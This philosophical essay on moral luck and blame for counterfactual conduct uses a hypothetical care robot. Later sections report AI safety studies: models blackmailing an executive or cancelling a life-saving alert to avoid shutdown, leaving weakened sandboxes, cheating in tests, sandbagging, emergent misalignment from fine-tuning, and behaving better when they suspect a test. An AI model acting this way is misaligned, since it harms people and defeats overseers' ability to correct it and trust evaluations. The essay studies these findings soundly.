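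### The judge who took no bribe

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined two judges, Judge Actual and Judge Counterfactual, each of whom would freely take a bribe. Only Judge Actual gets an offer, and he takes it. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, uses them to explain Zimmerman's view. The argument runs:

1. Two people deserve different degrees of blame only if they differ in something under their control.
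2. Each judge would freely take a bribe if somebody offered him one.
3. The judges differ only because somebody offered Judge Actual a bribe, and neither judge controlled that.
4. So they deserve the same degree of blame.
5. Judge Actual deserves a good deal of blame for taking the bribe.
6. So Judge Counterfactual deserves just as much, although he has taken nothing.

*Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) explains why the fifth step is essential. The first four steps show only that the judges are equally culpable, so someone could start from Judge Counterfactual's clean record and conclude that neither is to blame. The same reasoning would excuse almost everyone, because for nearly any wrongdoer we can imagine a counterpart who never had the opportunity. To avoid this result, Zimmerman needs a fact about Judge Counterfactual that makes him as culpable as a bribe-taker. The only plausible candidate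 is that he would have taken the bribe. Hanna calls this strategy the counterfactual gambit.

Zimmerman claims that Judge Counterfactual is as blameworthy as Judge Actual, because he would freely have taken the bribe. The scope of his responsibility is still zero, since there is nothing he is responsible for. Zimmerman would say the same even if taking the bribe would have been out of character for the judge, so this is more than a judgement of character.

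The argument also extends to constitutive luck. Hartman's example is Henry, a timid man who walks away when Tim insults him. If Henry had grown up hot-tempered, he would freely have attacked Tim. On Zimmerman's view, Henry deserves praise for walking away, but he is also blameworthy because of what he would have done.

Zimmerman admits that his argument doesn't cover traits that are essential to a person. Someone with such a trait could not have existed without it, so there is no truth about what he would have done without it. Zimmerman doesn't think timidity is essential to anyone. This limit may apply more readily to robots than to people. If engineers had trained the care robot on entirely different data, they might have made a different robot rather than the same robot with different values. Zimmerman's argument would then cover what this robot would do on other wards, but not what it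 would have done after different training.

Most people would still hesitate to condemn Judge Counterfactual. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, attribute this mainly to doubt about what he would do. In their example, Green and White are each determined to kill Orange, and Green does it first. If Green says that White is just as bad, White can reply that nobody will ever know for sure. They add that people condemn someone more the closer he comes to acting, which makes sense if coming close is evidence that he would have gone through with it.

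### Blame for acts unlike anything one has done

Hartman objects on moral grounds to other implications of Zimmerman's view. Sandra is a mild-mannered woman who, in circumstances very different from her own, would freely organise the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people. Zimmerman's view implies that she is as blameworthy as someone who has organised a genocide, though nothing in her actual life resembles one. It also implies that a janitor who would have become a chemist and cured cancer in other circumstances deserves as much praise as someone who did cure it.

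This blame also seems to have no limit. Each of us would do wrong in countless possible situations, perhaps infinitely many, and Zimmerman himself says his view "opens up the floodgates". Hartman points out that our real choices would then make hardly any difference to how blameworthy we are. A man who robbed his neighbour would add just one wrong to the enormous number he would have committed in other situations.

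Zimmerman could accept the enormous stock and say that everyone has one, so it gives nobody a special reason to feel guilty. But then the verdict that the care robot is culpable would be much less interesting, because the nurse who switches it on would be culpable too.

Hartman also tries to show that blaming someone for what he would do in other circumstances makes no sense. In his example, Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would go to a casino in despair and freely gamble away the family's savings. This would be out of character, and he believes it would be wrong. His wife, Jan, somehow knows that he would do it, and resents him. Hartman follows philosophers who see blame as a protest against the attitude that a wrongdoer's conduct expresses. If Paul gossips about Jennifer and she gets angry with him, she is challenging his assumption that he may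 treat her like that. Charles has made no such assumption, so Jan has nothing to protest. Hartman concludes that Charles is not blameworthy at all.

That conclusion doesn't follow merely from Jan's failure to get a message across. A dead man can't receive a message either, yet he may still deserve his daughter's resentment. A stronger reason is that nothing in Charles's present attitudes deserves protest, though this depends on the details of his case. If he already thought that his own comfort mattered more than his family's security, Jan could protest against that today, whether or not he ever lost his job. Similarly, the care robot has an attitude to object to if it already ranks the staff's rest above a patient's life, but it is more like Charles if it would adopt that ranking only after some unusual breakdown.

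### What could easily have happened

Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, tries to keep Zimmerman's equal treatment of the judges without blaming people like Sandra. He argues that not everything beyond our control is a matter of luck. On his definition, an event is lucky or unlucky for someone only if she lacks control over it, it matters to her, and it could easily have failed to happen. Philosophers express the last condition in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A lucky event happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds, meaning those most like our own.

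Peels considers two brothers, Karl and Heinrich, during the Second World War. Heinrich betrays a Jew whose hiding place he happens to know. Karl would do the same but happens not to know of a hiding place. Peels thinks they are equally blameworthy, since Karl could easily have found out. Alex, who lives in Australia sixty years later, would also have betrayed somebody if he had lived in the wartime Netherlands with a different character, but that possibility is too remote for it to be luck that he didn't. Peels can therefore blame Alex less than the brothers, and need not blame himself for the human sacrifices he might have performed as an Aztec priest.

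He also denies that someone can be blameworthy without being to blame for anything. On his view, Karl is to blame for a fact about himself, namely that he would betray a Jew if he learned of a hiding place.

Hartman answers that an ordinary person could easily have done something terrible. Ben is an average man whose parents could very easily have boarded a certain aeroplane but did not. If they had, technical errors by the maintenance crew would have killed them, and Ben, in his grief, would have murdered several of the airline's employees. On Peels's view, the real Ben seems to be as blameworthy as a murderer because his parents could so easily have taken that flight.

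Kosterec (2024), in *On the Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, disputes whether this example works. He says it falls outside Peels's definition because an unlucky event has to happen in our world, and the crash happens in most nearby worlds but not in ours. But he seems to be considering the wrong event. In our world, Ben's parents missed the flight. Ben didn't control that, it mattered to him, and it could easily have gone otherwise, so it was lucky by Peels's definition. Kosterec also suggests a repaired version in which Ben's parents do board the plane in our world, and he thinks this version is a problem for Peels.

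Nearness also depends on things that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the care robot is about to start work in a hospital whose staff often ask not to be disturbed. The possibility that it will let someone die is now very close. Then the hospital cancels the order, and the robot stays in storage permanently. If only nearby possibilities count, the cancellation has made the robot less blameworthy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that luck makes no difference to how much blame anyone deserves.

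Peels treats lack of control that doesn't involve luck as a separate problem. He discusses Jenny, who lives in a peaceful democracy but would have become a racist if she had grown up in Nazi Germany. He does not blame her for this, because she has no control over what that upbringing would have made of her. But if a time machine could take her there with her present character, and she would then freely commit racist acts, Peels thinks we might blame her as much as someone who really lived there and committed them. So it matters whether we imagine someone in new circumstances with the character she has or with the one those circumstances would have given her.

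### Accepting that luck matters

Hanna rejects the assumption that people who would do something can be as culpable as people who do it. Jimmy, for example, has promised his wife to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. He would break his promise in some circumstances, but he is not as culpable as a man who breaks one, because he has noticed a weakness in himself and acted sensibly to keep his word.

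Peels replies that Jimmy would also freely avoid the restaurant, and that this makes him less blameworthy than a man who would drive straight to it. The reply explains the difference by giving Jimmy credit for how he handles his weakness, but Hanna doubts that the weakness itself adds any blame for a broken promise. A care robot could be in Jimmy's position if it recognised that it was too obedient, told the ward manager, and asked the staff never to give it the instruction. It would still be disposed to let a patient die if someone gave the instruction anyway, but it would have responded well to a good reason.

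Hanna imagines a character, Jenny, who grew up in an isolated utopia, never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny, and would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. He denies that she is as culpable as someone who actually collaborated. He argues that people are culpable for ignoring strong reasons, and someone in a utopia has no strong reason to prepare herself for a tyranny that will almost certainly never come. The developers of a care robot do have strong reasons to prepare it for a dying patient, but it doesn't follow that the robot itself has ignored any strong reasons.

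If Hanna is right, the argument about the two judges fails at its first step. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that we are assessable only for what depends on factors under our control. Judge Actual meets this condition because he could have refused the bribe, even though he didn't control whether he was offered one. But the condition doesn't imply that two people deserve equal blame whenever luck explains the difference between them. Hanna adds that Judge Counterfactual deserves no credit for not taking a bribe that nobody offered, but that nothing about him makes him as culpable as someone who took one.

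Some people will think this is unfair to Judge Actual. Hartman replies that blaming each judge only for what he has actually done holds both to the same standard. Zimmerman sees a kind of unfairness in unequal moral opportunities, but Hanna replies that it isn't obviously unfair if one person comes across a drowning baby and can be a hero while another never gets the chance. Fairness concerns how people distribute benefits and burdens, and it isn't clear that anyone distributes opportunities for guilt.

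Hanna's view is hardest to defend when someone has already tried to do harm. In a case that Zimmerman uses, an assassin named Georg has his rifle ready when a truck blocks his line of fire. Georg is hardly innocent, but Hanna can blame him for his actual intentions and preparations without blaming him for a killing that never happened. A care robot that merely has a disposition to harm has made no such preparations.

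### Whether there is a truth about what someone would do

Zimmerman's argument also requires that Judge Counterfactual would freely have taken the bribe. This is a problem for libertarians about free will, who hold that a free choice is not fully determined by earlier causes. If everything about the judge up to the moment of choice leaves both options open, it is hard to say what could make it true that he would have accepted. He never made the choice, and his character can't make it true either, because on this view it leaves him free to refuse. Hartman traces this objection to Robert Adams, who also defended blame for involuntary attitudes.

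Zimmerman suggests that a probability might be enough for responsibility. If there was a 99% probability that Georg would have fired, perhaps he is 99% as responsible as a man who did. Hartman replies that this has an absurd result in the case of Owen, who plans to kill a rival and has a 99% probability of doing it if he gets the chance. When the chance comes, Owen freely decides against it, but he would still be 99% as blameworthy as an attempted murderer because it was true that he would probably kill. Zimmerman might say that the choice cancels the earlier blame, but Hanna finds it equally strange that someone could be almost as guilty as a murderer until he decides not to kill.

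Compatibilists have less trouble finding the truths that Zimmerman needs. If earlier causes determine what people do, a complete description of the judge and his situation settles whether he takes the bribe. But compatibilists then have to accept causal luck, since the judge controls neither the laws of nature nor the distant past. Hartman argues that anyone who lets blame depend on causal luck has no good reason to exclude luck in circumstances. Compatibilists therefore lose the main reason for thinking that the truth about what Judge Counterfactual would do makes him guilty.

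A robot can resemble either kind of agent. If its operators remove the randomness from its processing, the same inputs produce the same action, and there is a definite truth about what it would do on a given night. If they leave the randomness in, there may be only a probability. A care robot that would stay silent in 99 cases out of 100 when a patient needs help might then call the nurse and save him. It would be odd to say that this robot was nearly as guilty as if it had let him die.

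### Punishing what someone is

The US Supreme Court has considered whether a state may punish a person for a condition without proof of an act. In the early 1960s it was a crime in California to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum sentence of ninety days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer noticed scars and discoloration on Lawrence Robinson's arms. At Robinson's trial, the judge told the jury that they could convict him for being an addict without finding that he had used drugs in the city. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Court overturned his conviction and held that imprisoning someone for being addicted was cruel and unusual punishment.

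Justice Potter Stewart's opinion relied heavily on the idea that addiction is an illness, and compared the law with one that jailed people for having a cold. That reasoning would not protect someone whose disposition to take bribes is not an illness. Justice John Marshall Harlan gave a reason that applies more widely. He thought that addiction might be no more than a strong propensity to use drugs, so the jury could have convicted Robinson merely for wanting to commit a crime.

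The Court has since kept the rule narrow. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), it upheld an alcoholic's conviction for public drunkenness because he was on trial for going out in public while drunk, not for being an alcoholic. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), it allowed a city to punish homeless people for camping on public land because it considered camping an act.

These decisions limit what a state may punish but do not settle what people deserve. Zimmerman could accept all of them. He might say that Judge Counterfactual is as culpable as Judge Actual, but that no government should have the power to jail people for crimes they never had the chance to commit, since officials would make mistakes and abuse that power. Someone who agrees with Hanna would say that the law is right simply because Judge Counterfactual has done nothing to deserve jail.

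### What copies of a robot can show

It is harder to be sure what a human would do than what a robot would do. Nobody can return a judge to an earlier moment to test whether he would have taken a bribe, but engineers can restart copies of a robot from the same state and test them as often as they like.

Imagine two care robots of the same model, one in Leeds and the other in York. One night in Leeds, the staff ask not to be disturbed, a patient's heart fails, and the robot lets him die without calling them. No such night has occurred in York. Engineers copy the York robot and repeatedly run the copy through a detailed reconstruction of the night in Leeds. The copy stays silent every time. Assume the reconstruction is faithful, though this would be hard to establish in practice.

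Evidence of what the York robot would do might be as strong as evidence of actual wrongdoing, which Enoch and Marmor thought could never be true for a would-be Nazi collaborator. White's retort that nobody will ever know does not apply to the robot. The test also resembles Peels's time machine, because the engineers keep the robot's present character and change only its circumstances. If people are reluctant to condemn a mere disposition chiefly because they are unsure of it, they should be much more willing to condemn the York robot than Judge Counterfactual.

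The hospital in York would have reason to withdraw its robot at once. The two robots are equally dangerous in the same conditions, and if the silence expresses indifference to patients, they have equally bad characters. But the dead man's family in Leeds can say that the robot there failed him, while no patient in York can yet say this of theirs.

Better evidence doesn't settle whether that difference matters. In the argument about the judges, the tests support only the second step, about what each judge would do, and not the moral principle in the first. Hartman supposed that Jan knew exactly what Charles would do, and still denied that Charles was to blame. Zimmerman would consider Judge Counterfactual culpable even if nobody found out about him. People who agree about everything the York robot would do can therefore still disagree about whether it deserves blame.

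Testing also makes the objection about unlimited blame more concrete. Engineers could test the York robot in a million situations and might discover that it would freely abandon a patient after a six-hour argument that no real visitor would think of making. Zimmerman would have to count this against the robot. Peels could ignore it as too remote, but not if someone who would make that argument moved to York.

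Because robots can be copied, we must also decide who the agent is, a difficulty that human cases do not have. If each running robot is a separate agent, the York robot has done no more wrong than an innocent woman whose twin is a murderer, and the copies in the simulation have not let anyone real die. But some people may regard the model itself as the agent, acting in both hospitals at once. They would then blame it for a real death, without having to decide whether a disposition alone deserves blame.

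## How a robot's dispositions are inferred from training and tests

The engineers in York could replay the night in Leeds exactly, so they knew what their robot would do. Developers of real robots have weaker evidence, which comes from what the robot learned from, how it learned, and how it behaved in tests. They use this evidence to infer how the robot would act in new situations, and therefore how dangerous it is, but not whether it is to blame.

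### Bad training that spreads

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change how it does one task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplies computer code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

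In a control experiment, a second model was fine-tuned on code that was just as flawed, but the user in these examples explained that he needed insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become misaligned. So the first model apparently became misaligned because its examples implied that the assistant would deceive a user who trusted it. A developer could not have predicted which model would praise slavery from knowing only that both had learned to write insecure code.

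Later work has reproduced the effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, while the model's score on a separate honesty test fell much less, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity, as it answered, in a direction associated with honesty in the original model. This cut misaligned answers to between 21% and 24% and made the model more honest than it had been before the fine-tuning. Its training history had not changed, so that history alone would have been a poor guide to its new behavior.

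*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damage is also uneven. A model may answer one question badly and another well after the same narrow training. The paper also reports that the model's internal activity on a question before that training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Bad training therefore seems to act on tendencies that differ between topics, and a full history would have to include what the model was like before that training.

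### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, suggests that reading the training data and removing anything bad may not be enough to avoid these problems. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as loving owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers, which did not mention owls. In one experiment, the student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers to over 60%.

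Bad conduct could pass between models in the same way. The student of a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations from the training data. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The transfer generally failed if teacher and student had started from different base models, so the numbers did not encode the misalignment in a form that every model could learn.

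Here, knowing where the data came from would have been more useful than reading it. But the effect may depend on how developers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Researchers had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and had also shown it in two small open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results for its models.

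Training history can therefore greatly change the probability of bad conduct, but it doesn't show for certain what a model will do. The fine-tuned Llama model was far more likely to give misaligned answers than before, but most of its answers were still not misaligned. A clean-looking history is also only weak evidence of good conduct, since a robot can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Developers still have to run tests, though a suspicious history can help them decide what to test.

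### What a robot can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a system can do if it tries. Testers tell it to do the task, give it suitable tools and look for its best performance. A disposition test measures what a system tends to do when nobody has told it to do harm. Testers put it in a situation where a harmful act is available, and perhaps tempting, and count how often it chooses that act. For example, an anaesthetist is able to kill a patient, but we hope she is not disposed to.

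The two kinds of test can lead to very different conclusions about the same system. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The more widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from both kinds of test. In a capability test on 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

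The disposition test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could solve most of the tasks only by going outside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. It was better than Opus 5.5 at finding weaknesses in software, but about equally likely to overstep its limits.

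Companies may restrict a model because of what it can do or what it is disposed to do. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because attackers could have used it to break into essentially all the software on Earth. This reason concerns capability and would apply even if the model never harmed anyone on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 assesses capability and alignment separately. It judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. On alignment, it raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

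A single exercise can also provide evidence of both capability and disposition. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asks models to find hidden strings of text by breaking into simulated systems, under clear rules. Finding the string is evidence of capability, and breaking the rules to get it is evidence of disposition. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study sometimes cheated. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and the institute thought that the details of each model's training substantially affected cheating rates. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because the automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

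Capability tests and disposition tests each rely on assumptions about what the other measures. A model that cheats on a capability test may look more capable than it is. A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models could do this on purpose. If a robot leaves a bank account alone because it cannot work out how to access it, that is not evidence of honesty.

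### Blackmail and a locked server room

The best-known disposition test is Anthropic's simulated workplace, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In the main scenario, the model handles email for an invented firm and can send messages without approval. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down and replace it that afternoon, and that he is having an affair. Nobody suggests blackmail, but the scenario leaves few other ways to prevent the shutdown.

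In one test scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

The lethal scenario resembles the case of the care robot. The executive who wants to replace the model is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and rising heat. An automatic alert will summon help unless the model cancels it, which its instructions allow only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving the man to die. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was extremely contrived.

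The study found conditions under which many models chose harm, but these percentages do not estimate how often AI models blackmail people at work. The researchers designed the scenarios to combine a threat to the model with an opportunity for harm, and the two will rarely occur together so clearly in a real office.

Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This suggests that ordinary tests could make a model look much safer than it is.

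But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached in each run, so the comparison is not a proper experiment. Perhaps in the runs where it reasoned more carefully, it both noticed the artificial details and thought of a reason not to blackmail anyone. A model's statement about what it believes may also be inaccurate. If it really believed that the man in the server room was fictional, cancelling the alert would be weak evidence of how it values human life.

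A later rerun of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), found by contrast no harmful actions in 48 runs with models from several companies. Developers may have trained the newer models to behave better, but the models may also have learned to recognise the scenarios, which had been public for some time. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. In many of the blackmail runs, the answer also broke off before the model stated an action, although its reasoning seemed to be heading for a refusal.

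Forty-eight runs are also too few to rule out occasional harm. Even if each run had a 6% chance of blackmail, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in all 48.

### When a model suspects a test

A driver who knows an examiner is beside him can show that he is able to drive carefully, but not that he will next week. AI testers call the equivalent problem evaluation awareness, or test awareness, and it has grown as models have become more capable. In UK AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the institute's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

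Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An automated investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a second model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, because a model can consider whether it is in a test, conclude that it doesn't matter, and act as it would have anyway.

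Newer models may do well in tests mainly because they recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI about whether training or test awareness explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better. The published figures for three Anthropic models provide a rough check.

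| Model | Went outside the weakened sandbox (Help Net Security) | Test awareness affected a choice (cheema) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had nearly the same score for test awareness, yet Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox about six times as often. This is weak evidence that test awareness doesn't explain everything, because the awareness scores and the sandbox rates come from different sets of tests, and a model's test awareness might be higher in one set than in the other. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it makes the behaviour better or worse.

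Testing can make a model's behaviour look worse than it is in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, they mentioned that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

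The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. A low score might therefore reflect a wrong guess about what was being tested more than recklessness. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the test was still useful because models that scored better on it also tended to behave better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

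Believing that a situation is simulated does not always excuse bad behaviour. In 2026, some models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic explains that in its own cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran one such test in a simulated copy. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

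Testers have three main ways to reduce the problem. They can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. They can also separately measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) does this for models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. Finally, they can look for evidence inside the model. Anthropic reports from such an analysis that Mythos 5 was aware that its actions were transgressive when it acted recklessly or destructively for a user. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but does not settle whether the model was culpable.

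### Whether character is stable at all

All these tests assume that a robot will behave much the same outside the test as in it. Some philosophers doubt that this holds even for people. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), drew on social psychology to argue for situationism, the view that circumstances explain far more of what people do than traits such as compassion do. Situationists often cite a 1973 experiment in which students at a theological college passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry.

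Harman suspected that there might be no such thing as character. Doris allowed for narrow traits, such as being honest in examinations, but doubted that they together make a person honest in general. Critics question some of the experiments or argue that the results show only that virtue is rare. A more basic limitation of the experiment with the students is that each student passed the man only once, either hurried or not, so nobody knows whether those who walked past in a hurry would have stopped if they had not been hurried.

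With language models, researchers can put the same system in both situations. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 60 short stories and pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, but morally irrelevant to the choices the model would face. A story might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. After being shown a story or picture, the model chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the action that followed a common moral rule.

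Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose that action. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, where the probability fell by more than 30 percentage points on average even though the right answer was clear. But this figure compares an unpleasant story with no story, and pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's scores. The unpleasantness itself caused a smaller part of the drop. Pictures had much weaker effects, averaging little more than one percentage point.

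Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably stop it from affecting their answers. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. After reading about an untidy roommate, one model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and considered what such a person would probably do. It may have been predicting behaviour instead of deciding what was right, which would make its answers poor evidence of its own values.

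Three of the four main models in the study were small, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025 and showed no significant effect in many of the comparisons. The results therefore do not show that the best models of late 2026 are equally unstable, but they give testers a reason to vary details that should not matter. If the care robot calls the nurse on quiet nights but fails to do so after a visitor has complained about the smell, a test without the complaint would miss that failure.

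If Doris's view also applies to robots, testers should describe a robot's dispositions narrowly. They can check the prediction that it stays silent when told not to disturb the staff, but calling it "callous" is a claim about its behavior across many kinds of situation and would need evidence from many kinds of test.

### Rare failures and many nights

Even a stable and very good disposition can be dangerous if a robot acts often enough. Suppose that whenever a patient needs help, the care robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the patient die. If a hospital group's robots face 20,000 such situations, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such death is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and the average number of deaths is two.

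A human nurse who was equally reliable and met 200 such situations in her career would have only about a 2% chance of ever letting a patient die, but her disposition would be no better than the robots'. The robots are more dangerous as a group because they face a hundred times as many situations, so the greater danger is not evidence about their character.

Tests can easily miss such a rare failure. A robot with this disposition would have about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a death. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real nights closely. The opposite mistake, judging a robot dangerous when it would never have hurt anyone, becomes more serious when people want to punish based on a prediction.

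The assumption that failures are independent also matters a great deal, because robots that run the same software share the same weaknesses. Suppose instead that the robots fail only in response to one unusual wording of the instruction not to disturb the staff, but then fail every time, and that one hospital in 10,000 uses this wording. If the group has 20 hospitals, each with 1,000 situations in which a patient needs help, the average number of deaths is still two, but the chance that anyone dies is now only about 0.2%. If one of the hospitals uses the wording, however, all 1,000 of its patients who need help will die unless somebody notices and stops the robots.

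## Whether a robot may be punished for harm it has not yet done

Some of the robots that a test flags as dangerous would never have hurt anyone. This mistake does little harm if engineers only inspect those robots again, but it is serious if someone punishes them, assuming robots can deserve punishment. Philosophers call punishment for a predicted offence prepunishment. Most who have written about it think it is wrong even if the prediction is certain, but they disagree about why.

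### A fine for tomorrow's speeding

*Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (Tomlin 2015) quotes the story with which the philosopher Christopher New began the debate about pre-punishment in 1992. Ben is a traffic policeman in Alaska. He and Algy both know that Algy intends to break the speed limit on a remote road at 10:31 tomorrow, and that he will do it. Algy radios Ben and says he will pay the fine if Ben issues it now, but will leave the country without paying if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben issues the ticket and Algy pays. The next morning, Algy speeds as planned.

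New suggested that Ben might have acted rightly. It is wrong to punish someone for an offence he never commits, but Algy does commit this one. Retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment, should want Algy punished, and New saw no moral difference between punishing him before the offence and after it. Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) quotes his conclusion that perhaps "only epistemic, rather than moral, constraints" prevent prepunishment, meaning that the only obstacle may be that we don't know enough about the future.

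Algy's consent makes Ben's conduct look more acceptable, and the fine can look like a fee for permission to speed. In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman therefore considers a case in which Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for a night, and Algy speeds after his release. Kaiserman still finds nothing wrong in principle with the punishment, provided Ben knows that Algy will speed and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards.

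Even if this is right, Algy may not be guilty while he sits in jail. Tomlin points out that Ben's defenders can justify the punishment by saying either that Algy already deserves it because he will commit the offence, or that he deserves nothing yet and Ben is punishing him in advance for what he will deserve tomorrow. Anyone who gives the second justification admits that Ben has jailed a man who is not yet guilty, but thinks it would be worse if Algy escaped punishment altogether.

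To show that people can deserve things because of what they will do, Kaiserman gives the example of a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve honours before he leaves. If he backs out, many people would say that he never deserved them. But this soldier has already volunteered, and we may honour him partly because we trust him to go. New used the similar example of kamikaze pilots honoured before they fly. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) notes that we may reasonably set higher standards for punishing people than for rewarding them, because punishment is a harm.

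### Time to change one's mind

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that prepunishment fails to respect people as moral agents. Until Algy breaks the limit, he can still decide not to. Smilansky called this a "window of moral opportunity" and thought Ben must leave it open, however sure he is of what Algy will do.

New answered that if Ben knows Algy won't change his mind, waiting is "no more than an empty gesture". Ben might even show Algy more respect by taking him at his word than by assuming he is too weak-willed to do what he intends. This reply works only if Ben knows what Algy will do. If he were only 95% sure, waiting would serve a purpose, because in one such case in twenty the driver would keep to the speed limit.

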